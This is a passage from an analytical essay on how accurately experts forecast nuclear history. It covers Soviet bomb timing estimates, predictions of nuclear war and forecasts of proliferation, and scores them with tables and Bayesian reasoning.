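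Yudkowsky also argues that hardly anyone outside the project expected the bomb. Aird points out that wartime secrecy explains much of this, and that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had programs of their own. He found no clear evidence of what scientists who did not know about these programs expected. Wright told his story from memory seven years after the event, and the original remark may have expressed only frustration.

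Aird's more serious objection, a familiar one to lists of failures, is that people who look for experts' mistakes will find four whether experts are wrong 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. Commenters offered two good replies. One was that there are few important technologies. If there are only a hundred, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2 percent of important technologies surprise nearly everyone. The other was that most expert predictions of the twentieth century have flaws like these, so a critic can always find some reason not to count a failure.

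The 2 percent argument is sound, but it gives only a minimum, and it concerns how often the world is surprised rather than how often experts who deny a possibility are wrong. The well-known list also leaves out nuclear physicists' correct forecasts that a bomb would work. Frisch and Peierls, the MAUD Committee and the National Academy of Sciences all made this forecast years before anyone had enough uranium-235 to try.

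## Estimating when the Soviet Union would have the bomb

Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible. American planners then wanted to know how soon another country would build one, and the only likely candidate was the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists exploded their first atomic bomb, which used plutonium, in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. Stalin's government kept the test secret, but five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust in its filters. President Truman announced the explosion on September 23.

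Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb come close to a controlled test of forecasters, because over four years many informed people predicted the date of the same event, and their own side had already built such a bomb. Most of the table comes from two histories that gathered these estimates, Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Vincent Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013). Most of the intelligence estimates come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), by the CIA historian Donald Steury. "Too late" means that the forecaster expected the bomb after August 1949.

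| Forecaster | Date | Estimate | Main reason | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant | September 19, 1944 | The secret could not last long | A free country cannot keep such secrets | Too vague to score |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration | Soviet physicists could repeat the work | Up to 1 year too early |
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | Industrial problems | 3 to 6 years too late |
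| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | Able Soviet physicists | 2 years too late |
| Irving Langmuir | November 1945 | 3 years | Excellent scientists, high regard for science | 9 months too early |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | Weak industry, poor engineers | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | "Perhaps two years" | None given | 20 months too early |
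| Harrison Brown | Early 1946 | Perhaps 3 years | Able Soviet scientists | A few months at most |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe | 1946 | 5 years | Talent, industry, motive and ore | About 2 years too late |
| Central Intelligence Group | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Past experience and conjecture | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | None given | At least 2 years too late |
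| Groves | June 1948 | Not before 1955 | Size of the American plants | At least 6 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | Scarce uranium | 16 months too late |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 earliest | Scarce uranium, American experience | Almost 4 years too late (earliest date: 10 months) |

Most of the forecasters expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. The ratio of the actual time to the predicted time is 0.64 for Szilard and between 0.19 and 0.25 for Groves's Senate testimony of November 1945. Langmuir expected the bomb too early, and his ratio is 1.25.

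The forecasters were not all predicting the same event. The physicist James Franck chaired a committee at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago that wrote the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report. The committee wrote that "other nations" might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight or ten to draw even. Houghton treats the shorter figure as a forecast of a Soviet bomb. That is a fair reading, since the committee had just discussed Soviet physicists, but it did not name the Soviet Union there.

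The forecast of parity was much too early, even though the Americans kept up the intensive work it assumed. William Burr (2009) notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. The American stockpile was still many times larger in 1955.

Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), summarizing a book by Gordin, credits the US Air Force with having been right. Gordin attributes this to self-interest. The Air Force would carry the bombs and gained from a near threat, while the Navy feared becoming obsolete and preferred a distant one. But the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, sent to Truman in July 1948, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and recorded that Air Force intelligence agreed. Air Force intelligence issued an assessment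 with the same conclusion six weeks before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

### Why physicists expected a short monopoly

Franck and his colleagues judged that Soviet scientists, who had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940, had enough experience to retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard Washington tried to hide them. The committee also doubted that anyone could monopolize the uranium supply. The Soviet Union already mined radium, which occurs in uranium ore, and a country with a fifth of the world's land probably had large deposits. The committee accepted that American industry was stronger, but thought this would only give the United States more and better bombs, without stopping a rival from building its first.

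In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos warned that another country might need less than the six and a half years the United States had taken to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, they argued, so a second country could skip much of the laboratory work.

These scientists had better evidence about their Soviet colleagues than most officials did, because many had studied or worked with them in Western Europe before the war. Peter Kapitza, for example, had worked under Rutherford at Cambridge for over ten years. Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric, had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945. According to Time's *Science*, he came back impressed by its scientists and by how much the country valued science.

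Seitz and Bethe were more systematic than Langmuir. They compared several countries by motive, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium. They estimated five years, which was less accurate than Langmuir's estimate.

### Why Groves expected a long one

Groves agreed that the physics was not especially hard. He thought the hard part was building the factories, and he consulted the companies that had built the American ones. A DuPont official told him by telephone in May 1945 that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant had "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". On June 1, Groves heard four more executives give their views to a government committee.

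| Executive | Plant | Time the Soviet Union would need |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Carpenter, DuPont | Plutonium production | At least 4 or 5 years, with the basic plans |
| George Bucher, Westinghouse | Electromagnetic separation of uranium | At least 3 years, with German help |
| James Rafferty, Union Carbide | Separation of uranium by gas diffusion | At least 10 years, or 3 with stolen American know-how |
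| James White, Tennessee Eastman | Electromagnetic separation of uranium | No figure; doubted that the Soviets could make precise enough equipment |

Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident of his twenty-year estimate as each man spoke, but their figures do not support it. A country needs only one source of bomb material, so the fastest route determines how soon it can build a bomb. The Soviet Union made its first bomb with plutonium from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Carpenter's estimate was therefore the relevant one, and it implied a date of about 1950 for the plant.

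Groves's estimates depended on conditions that readers tend to miss. In October 1945 he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was and how far it ignored secrecy. Stalin did make an all-out effort, and the low end of Groves's range, 5 years, was only about a year too long, which was closer than Szilard's estimate that month. Groves's main mistake was giving too little weight to the possibility of such an effort. In November he told the Senate that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, and that if he was wrong, it might need 40 or 50.

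By June 1948 he was claiming in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would have needed a decade to build the bomb even if the United States had sent them all its blueprints in 1945. The blueprints for the Oak Ridge uranium plants alone would cover about 500 acres and weigh more than 230 tons. These numbers measure how much work the Americans did, not how much of it a second builder would have to repeat. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls the mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent will do things as you would.

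Others argued that a dictatorship could not do original science. Their main evidence was Trofim Lysenko, a botanist who rejected genetics and persuaded the Soviet leadership to impose his views on biology. Some physicists took this argument seriously. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had published an accurate warning about Soviet physics in 1946, devoted its May 1949 issue to Lysenko's influence and what it might mean for atomic physics. Soviet biology turned out to be a poor guide to Soviet physics, perhaps because a government that wanted a bomb needed its physicists.

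Bush, who had directed American wartime research, also wrote in 1949 that Soviet science lacked "the resourcefulness of free men". He conceded that a dictatorship could order people to make an effort however much it hurt, and this mattered most. He forecast that it would probably take some years for there to be two large, comparable stockpiles, so the first Soviet test did not refute his forecast.

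### Uranium and the evidence from Bitterfeld

Groves was confident partly because he secretly controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, by Gordin's figure, through an Anglo-American agency called the Combined Development Trust. The figure was misleading because few people had had reason to look for uranium before the war. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium, compared with 50 percent or more in the best Western ore, but it was usable.

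Intelligence analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt this assumption. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, revealed that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury says so much calcium of that purity could have had no other use. Shipping papers later showed some of it going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German specialist Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium. The quantity of calcium implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

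In June 1947 the analysts recognized that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they believed that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, which they considered too little for such a program, so they concluded that it had at most a small experimental reactor. The supposed shortage was a weak reason to expect a late bomb even by their own figures, since about 2,600 tons of uranium would have lasted more than three and a half years at 60 tons a month. Scarce ore did slow the Soviet program, as Gordin and Steury both accept, but a shortage limits the number of bombs more than it delays the first. In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet ore, and therefore of the possible stockpile, to a maximum of 20 or 50 bombs by 1955, but left its estimated date for the first bomb unchanged.

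The same 1947 report contained one of the most accurate dates that American intelligence produced. As a worst case, the analysts supposed that the Soviets had reached the point that Fermi's team had reached in December 1942 and would advance at the American pace. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from Fermi's reactor to the Trinity test, so the analysts counted 31 months from June 1947 and arrived at January 1950. They called this the "absolute lower limit", but the Soviets tested their first bomb four months earlier, in August 1949. The first Soviet reactor had already started in December 1946, and counting 31 months from then gives July 1949.

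American intelligence also knew that Riehl, the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz and other German specialists were working for the Soviets, but judged that the lack of good ore canceled out their help. After the test, many Americans instead gave the Germans most of the credit. The Germans helped most clearly with producing uranium metal, which was valuable but only one part of the work. Houghton shows that the wartime American mission to Europe had found Germany years away from a bomb, so Steury overstates German progress when he writes that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German nuclear physicist, was on the verge of building one when the Americans captured him.

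### How the forecasts slid forward

Forecasts became less accurate as the first Soviet test approached. Most estimates that scientists made in 1945 and 1946 fell between 1948 and 1951. In 1948 Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said 1952 at the earliest, and Oppenheimer wrote that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". He admitted in 1954 that this was "a bad guess". In November 1948 the journalist William Laurence predicted that the American monopoly would last about four more years, but it ended less than ten months later.

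Gordin observes that people who said "five years" in 1945 said the same in 1947 and 1949. Their estimates should have become shorter, because a bomb program accumulates reactors, metal and trained people, which should raise its chance of success in the coming year. Repeating the same estimate would be consistent if that chance stayed constant. An event with the same chance $p$ of happening every year always has an expected wait of $1/p$, which is five years if the chance is 20 percent.

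In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 the CIA's analysts doubted there would be one before 1953, and from July 1948 they consistently gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury says their projections became "more precise but less accurate". The timing ratio was 0.23 for the July 1948 estimate and 0.04 for the one issued on July 1, 1949. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA office that evidently had not heard about it still predicted a first bomb in mid-1953.

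Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the agency's earliest date for a Soviet bomb, which he had described to Truman as only "remotely possible". The Soviet test came even earlier, so the agency had treated the actual outcome as practically impossible. Senator Eugene Millikin had good reason to call this a "very bad mis-estimate".

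### Espionage and the scientists' success

Time reported that after Truman's announcement, the chemist Harold Urey said on behalf of American scientists, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." Soviet espionage, which their forecasts had left out, helped make them right. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, confessed in early 1950 to spying for the Soviets. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

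Without espionage, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. Langmuir's date would have been about two or three years too early instead of nine months, and the Franck Report's range would have been at least a year too early. The estimates by Szilard, Seitz and Bethe would have been more accurate. The test would not have come before the CIA's earliest date, but the agency's most probable date would still have been about two or three years too late. Groves's estimate of twenty years would still have been at least fourteen years too long. The physicists would therefore have been right that the monopoly would be short even without the spies, but spying partly explains why the closest estimates were so accurate.

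The Soviets also started earlier than many Americans assumed. Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of RAND established this largely from Soviet journals in the Library of Congress, and Time summarized their study. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940. The German invasion stopped the work in 1941, and it resumed on a laboratory scale in 1943. Ruggles and Kramish suggested that people should perhaps have been surprised that the bomb took so long. The early start supports the physicists, who had said in 1945 that Soviet scientists already knew the basics.

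Gordin gives the scientists less credit. He points out that the obstacles Groves named, such as scarce uranium and damaged industry, slowed the Soviets most. He argues that everyone missed Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to pay for the bomb and to strip factories from Eastern Europe. In his view, the physicists' estimates were closer because physics was the one part of the job that the state could not speed up through terror. This explanation is incomplete, since Fuchs and other spies did speed up the physics. But Gordin is right that the physicists' argument included little about how a ruined economy would build the plants.

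Policy preferences may also have affected these estimates. Many of the scientists who gave short estimates wanted international control of atomic weapons, which looked more urgent if the American monopoly was about to end. Groves opposed international control, and the prospect of a long monopoly supported his position. Because the two sides had motives to give opposite estimates, one was likely to look right even if its reasoning was poor.

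### What went wrong in American intelligence

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. The pattern is loose, because Bethe and the members of Franck's committee had also worked inside the project. It fits Groves best. He did know about the uranium monopoly, but his knowledge covered only the ore found so far, and he used it to judge how much the Soviets could find.

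Houghton blames poor organization and low regard for Soviet science. During the war, Groves had run a single atomic intelligence service, which established that Germany had no bomb. After the war, the government broke it up, and agencies withheld information from one another. Officials assumed a Soviet bomb was years away, so they did not hurry to rebuild the service, and the weak intelligence that resulted gave them no reason to change their minds.

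Steury puts more of the blame on analysis. The analysts were mostly scientists and engineers, and he suggests that they trusted prewar geology more than reports from secret sources. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the responsible CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt only with the Soviet bomb. The Bitterfeld case supports Steury's account, because the analysts received and understood the calcium reports but still relied more on the ore figures. Better organization might have given them more evidence, but they might still not have believed it.

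Gordin's main lesson is that the phrase "having the bomb" was ambiguous. It could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile, and few forecasters said which they meant. Many of them said "five years", and this reassuring agreement hid the fact that their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted each other.

One simple baseline would have beaten almost everyone in the table. The Americans took three years and nine months to build the bomb after the National Academy's favorable report in November 1941, and adding the same period to August 1945 gives May 1949, three months too early. But that starting point is easy to choose in hindsight. Counting from the discovery of fission, the Americans took six and a half years, which would put the Soviet bomb in early 1952. The Los Alamos scientists had pointed out in 1945 that the Soviets already knew a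 bomb would work, which was a good reason to prefer the shorter figure.

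## Forecasts of nuclear war and of how many states would get the bomb

The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power when it tested a bomb in 1949. Forecasters then asked whether countries with the bomb would use it on each other, and how many more countries would build one. The best-known forecasts on both questions have so far proved much too gloomy. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026.

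### What the forecasters of war said

In *The Atomic Bomb*, his first article on the bomb, begun three days after Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) wrote that "either war or civilization must end." He argued that ending war would require an international authority with control of all uranium and the sole power to make atomic bombs, but he expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. He was right about that, and right that the Soviet Union and Britain would make their own bombs. He also thought nations would probably fight over uranium as they had over oil, but they have not. He expected that if both sides used atomic bombs in the next war, every large city would disappear and the survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages.

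War and civilization have both continued since 1945. Russell's choice between them left out limited war, in which a nuclear-armed country fights without using its nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

In a BBC talk in March 1947, according to the newspaper report *Britain's Fate in Atomic War*, Russell said war was certain to recur while there was no central government, and that it was "extremely optimistic" to allow 20 years for completing preventive measures. That December, according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, he told a London audience that another world war with atomic bombs would probably end all human, animal and plant life, though the account in The Spectator (1947) allows that a few Patagonians and Eskimos might survive.

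His most precise forecast opens the 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*. He predicted that by the end of the century, unless something "unforeseeable" happened, humanity would be extinct, would have fallen back into barbarism, or would live under a world government. As UnHerd (2021) points out, none of the three happened. His exception for the unforeseeable does not apply, because rival states kept their bombs without using them, a possibility the American strategist Bernard Brodie had described in 1946.

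Some famous statements from these years are advice, not forecasts. In his 1945 article Russell also considered a policy he thought less desirable than international control, in which the United States would use its temporary lead to force other countries to disarm, through "one or two wars" if necessary. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war in the early postwar years. John von Neumann went further and, according to an obituary in *Life* magazine, used to ask why the United States should bomb the Soviets tomorrow when it could do so today. If the obituary is accurate, that remark shows what he wanted, but not how likely he thought war was. Better evidence of that is a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, in which he wrote that the conflict with the Soviet Union would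 very probably lead to total war, and that the United States should therefore arm as fast as it could. He gave no date, so nobody could call the forecast wrong until the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991.

The British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist, made the most quoted forecast of nuclear war. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, in a passage reprinted in *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled Snow saying in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Snow actually told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that, without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, China and several other states would have bombs within six years at most, and that within ten years at most "some of those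 bombs are going off". He was thinking of accident, folly or madness, and a single accidental explosion would have made him right. He did call the outcome a certainty, based on statistics.

Herman Kahn, then at RAND, published *On Thermonuclear War* in the same year. According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn feared a "cataclysm" by 2000, perhaps as early as 1965, unless people thought more clearly about nuclear matters. He worried most about forces that an enemy could destroy in a first strike. If both sides had such forces, each would fear a surprise attack and be tempted to strike first, so even a minor crisis could start a war. *Some Problems in the Near Future* (Kahn, 1962) described a world in which many countries had nuclear weapons. In such a world, a quarrel over fishing rights might lead to a nuclear warning shot, and a submarine might destroy two cities without anyone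 knowing whose it was. Kahn concluded that "we may have thirty or forty years" before the system reached its breaking point.

| Forecast | Condition | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1945: war or civilization must end | None | None | Both continued |
| Russell, 1950: extinction, barbarism or world government | Nothing unforeseeable happens | 2000 | None of the three |
| Von Neumann, 1951: total war with the Soviet Union, "very probably" | None | None | No such war before the Soviet Union dissolved |
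| Snow, 1960: some bombs go off | No agreement to restrict nuclear weapons | 1970 | A partial agreement in 1963; no accidental nuclear explosion and no nuclear war |
| Kahn, 1960: a cataclysm | No clearer thinking | 2000, perhaps 1965 | No cataclysm; nobody can check the condition |
| Kahn, 1962: a breaking point | Nuclear weapons spread widely | Perhaps 1992 to 2002 | They did not spread widely |

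The forecasters of 1960 also had bad information about Soviet forces. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts written for the Brookings Institution, reports that in 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four.

### Scoring a war that did not happen

A conditional forecast can fail only if its condition was met. Russell's 1947 warning clearly failed, because nobody set up a world government and no nuclear war followed within his 20 years. Snow's forecast is harder to score, because the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty could count as the agreement he wanted. The treaty stopped its members from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they continued to test underground and the American stockpile kept growing until 1967. Snow had also described an arms race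 that continued and spread to other countries, and this did happen. His forecast should therefore count as a miss, though a less clear one than in Schelling's version. Kahn's forecast cannot be scored, since anyone can say afterwards that thinking about nuclear war became clear enough.

Forecasters of disaster can often also argue that their warnings prevented it. This defense works only if people did what the forecaster thought necessary. Russell said that only a world government could prevent disaster, and the world avoided disaster without one, so he was wrong about the remedy even if his campaigning made leaders more careful. Kahn has a better case. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he says he wrote his 1960 book partly to draw attention to ways of making war less likely. The United States did put missiles in submarines and underground silos, where they were much harder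 to destroy in a first strike, but it had begun both programs before his book came out.

Snow's statistical argument was valid in form. If each of $N$ warheads has a chance $\epsilon$ of exploding by accident in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion in ten years is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^{10N}.$$

With 30,000 warheads, this probability reaches 95 percent when $\epsilon$ is about 1 in 100,000. Nobody knew $\epsilon$ in 1960, and engineers could reduce it. The argument shows that an explosion eventually becomes nearly certain if the chance per warhead stays fixed, but it gives no reason to choose ten years over a thousand. Kahn made a more accurate forecast about accidents. He warned that a bomb's chemical explosives might go off without a nuclear explosion and scatter plutonium, and this happened after bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

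Someone who called war certain gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, when it does not happen. But one peaceful decade says little about people who gave lower probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war at 5 percent per decade and another puts it at 50 percent, and that at first we think each equally likely to be right. The first gave a 95 percent chance to a decade without war, and the second gave it 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, each such decade multiplies the odds in favor of the first forecaster by

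$$\frac{0.95}{0.50}=1.9.$$

| Decades without nuclear war | Odds in favor of the 5 percent forecaster | Probability that this forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 7 | 89 to 1 | 99% |

In 1960, about one decade after the Soviet test, a reasonable person could still have believed the second forecaster. By 2019, after seven decades, this was hard to do. Even someone who initially thought the second forecaster nine times as likely to be right would have favored the first after four decades without a war. A war would have multiplied the odds in favor of the first forecaster by 0.05/0.50, or one-tenth, canceling the effect of more than three decades without one.

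The same calculation barely distinguishes between low estimates. If one forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 percent per decade and another puts it at 5 percent, a decade without nuclear war shifts the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Seven such decades would raise confidence in the lower estimate from 50 percent to 57 percent. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that it was almost inevitable within a few decades, but it cannot show whether the risk was 1 percent or 5 percent per decade. Over a century, a risk of 5 percent per decade adds up to a 40 percent chance of war, while 1 percent adds up to less than 10 percent.

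### Near misses, luck and survivorship

The calculation assumes the danger was the same in every decade, but it was plainly higher in some years. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to arm the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, a training tape caused American warning computers to show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided it was a false alarm.

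These incidents show how a war might have begun, but not how likely it was. Suppose historians agreed on ten serious ones. If each had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the total chance was 40 percent and the world was fairly lucky. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the total was 1 percent, and the incidents mostly show that people check alarms before acting on them. Ten incidents without a war are too few to determine which estimate is right, because even if each had a 25 percent chance of leading to war, all ten would pass without one about once in eighteen tries.

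Survivorship makes the record harder to interpret, as it does for the fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, because a full nuclear war would have left few people to score the forecasts. The peaceful record is still some evidence that the risk was low, although some people conclude that it is none. Suppose there were 1,000 worlds with a 5 percent chance of war per decade and 1,000 with a 50 percent chance. After seven decades, about 698 of the safer worlds and 8 of the more dangerous ones would have had no war. Someone who knew only that they lived in one of these peaceful worlds should put the odds that it was one of the safer ones at about 89 to 1, as in the table. However, people in the 8 dangerous worlds that stayed peaceful would have the same record, and would be wrong to take it as proof that they had been safe.

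Survivorship bias also matters less for small nuclear wars. A single bomb dropped on an enemy army would have left almost everyone alive to record it, as would the accidental explosion Snow predicted. The absence of these smaller events is therefore better evidence than the absence of a full war. It counts against Snow and anyone who expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons of war. In 1960 Kahn called it almost unthinkable that either superpower would use atomic weapons against a small country that had none, and neither has done so.

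Scholars still dispute why there has been no nuclear war. Schelling called the sixty years without one a stunning achievement or, "if not achievement, what stunning good fortune". Believers in deterrence say that leaders avoided war because they knew how much they would lose. If so, forecasters who reasoned from the long history of wars between great powers missed how much the bomb had changed the incentives. The political scientist John Mueller disagrees, and in *Atomic Obsession* he calls nuclear weapons essentially irrelevant to the absence of a third world war. In his view, the forecasters were wrong to think that such a war was likely at all. Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be*, argues that the spread of the bomb has been less benign than the unbroken record of non-use suggests.

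All three views are consistent with the record of peace, so that record does not show which is right. The near misses are some evidence for luck, since the outcome of a few depended on one person's judgment. A forecaster who said 20 percent per decade in 1950 may have been sensible and somewhat unlucky, as Fermi may have been with his ten percent. Russell in 1950 and Snow left no room for luck in their forecasts.

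### How many countries would get the bomb

Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons are easier to score because they name countries and dates. In a 1957 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the president, American intelligence agencies judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce a nuclear weapon within ten years without foreign help. France tested one in 1960, but Canada and Sweden never built any. The next two countries to get the bomb were China, which tested one in 1964, and Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons but probably had them by 1967. The agencies had put both near the bottom of their list and thought they would need major foreign help. China did receive help from the Soviet Union and Israel from France, so the agencies were right about that need, but they did not expect either country to succeed so soon.

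Outside experts were more pessimistic. A 1960 study for the National Planning Association, an American research group, ranked countries by industry and technical skill. It concluded that twelve countries could produce a few plutonium bombs within five years, and that fourteen more lacked only money or trained people. Of these 26 countries, France, China, India and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons. Yusuf's version of the list does not include Israel.

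In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel, and expected falling costs to bring in more countries later. Of the eight, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built six bombs from about 1980, so half the countries he named eventually got the bomb.

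A month later Kennedy told a press conference that he was "haunted" by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and "15 or 20" by 1975. Yusuf gives his figure as 15 to 25 new nuclear states. Kennedy did mention 25 later in the same answer, as a possibility for the 1970s, but he was counting all nuclear powers, not only new ones. He also made the forecast conditional and said "may". He had been less careful in a 1960 election debate, when he said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a "nuclear capacity" by 1964. As 1964 approached, he gave nearly the same number but changed the date to 1975.

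| Date | Forecast number of nuclear powers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 (Kennedy, 1960) | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 (Kennedy, 1963) | 6 |
| 1973 | At least 12 (McNamara, 1963) | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 (Kennedy, 1963) | 7 |
| 1995 | 32 (Leonard Beaton, 1966) | 8 |
| 2026 | | 9 |

The actual numbers count Israel from 1967 and India from 1974. The nine states with nuclear weapons in 2026 are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

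Four countries already had the bomb in 1963, so Kennedy was forecasting 11 to 16 new nuclear powers by 1975, but there were only three. A simple trend line would have been much more accurate. The number of nuclear powers had grown from one in 1945 to four in 1963, or by one every six years. Continuing at that rate gives six in 1975, one fewer than there actually were. The same line gives 14 or 15 in 2026, when there are nine, so the spread has been slower since 1963 than before.

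In 1966, the intelligence agencies made the most accurate early forecast. They named only India as able to build a bomb in the next several years, and said that Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt were further off and would need foreign help. Three of those four countries later built nuclear weapons. According to Yusuf's table, though, the agencies expected an Indian test in 1967, which was much too early and gives a timing ratio of 8.

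### Whether countries lacked the ability or the wish

Yusuf attributes the exaggerated forecasts mainly to people confusing the ability to build a bomb with the desire for one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense secretary, made this assumption in 1960 when he wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. He was generalizing from four countries, and the first countries to build a bomb are likely to be the ones that want it most. He also seems to have been wrong at the time. In 1962 two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

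Beaton and Maddox's book makes it possible to test Yusuf's explanation, because they recorded ability and attitude separately for ten countries.

| Country | Could build a bomb by | Attitude in 1962 | First weapon or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1963 to 1965 | In favor | 1964 |
| India | 1963 to 1965 | Creating an option, though opinion was hostile | 1974 |
| Israel | 1968 to 1971 | Creating an option | About 1967 |
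| West Germany | 1965 | In favor, but through an alliance | None |
| Italy | 1966 | Only through an alliance | None |
| Canada, Japan | 1957, 1966 | Hostile | None |
| Sweden, Switzerland | 1969, 1970 | Hostile, but in dispute | None |
| Australia | 1971 | Uncertain | None |

Beaton and Maddox's dates implied that all ten countries would be able to build a bomb by 1971, so ability alone does not separate those that did from those that did not. Attitude separates them almost perfectly, since of the three that built bombs, one had openly wanted its own and two had been creating an option. Beaton and Maddox did not make full use of this evidence. They were right about Sweden and Canada, but they expected India and Israel to keep abstaining from building bombs. After China's test, Beaton abandoned this approach and forecast 32 nuclear powers by 1995, a figure Yusuf calls little more than conjecture.

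The explanation fits the public forecasts better than the secret ones. In 1960 the intelligence agencies listed seven countries, including Italy, Canada and Australia, as able to build a bomb in time but not interested, and none of them ever built one. McNamara also rated how much countries wanted the bomb, putting China at high and Israel and Egypt at moderate to high. If he had forecast from those ratings alone, he would have named three new nuclear powers, two of which had the bomb by 1973. Kennedy left the ratings out when he spoke in public.

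The other explanation is that the warnings worked. Governments that feared a world of twenty nuclear powers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament. Kennedy was asking for agreements of this kind when he said "unless we are successful", so his forecast is a much more plausible example of a self-defeating prediction than Russell's or Snow's.

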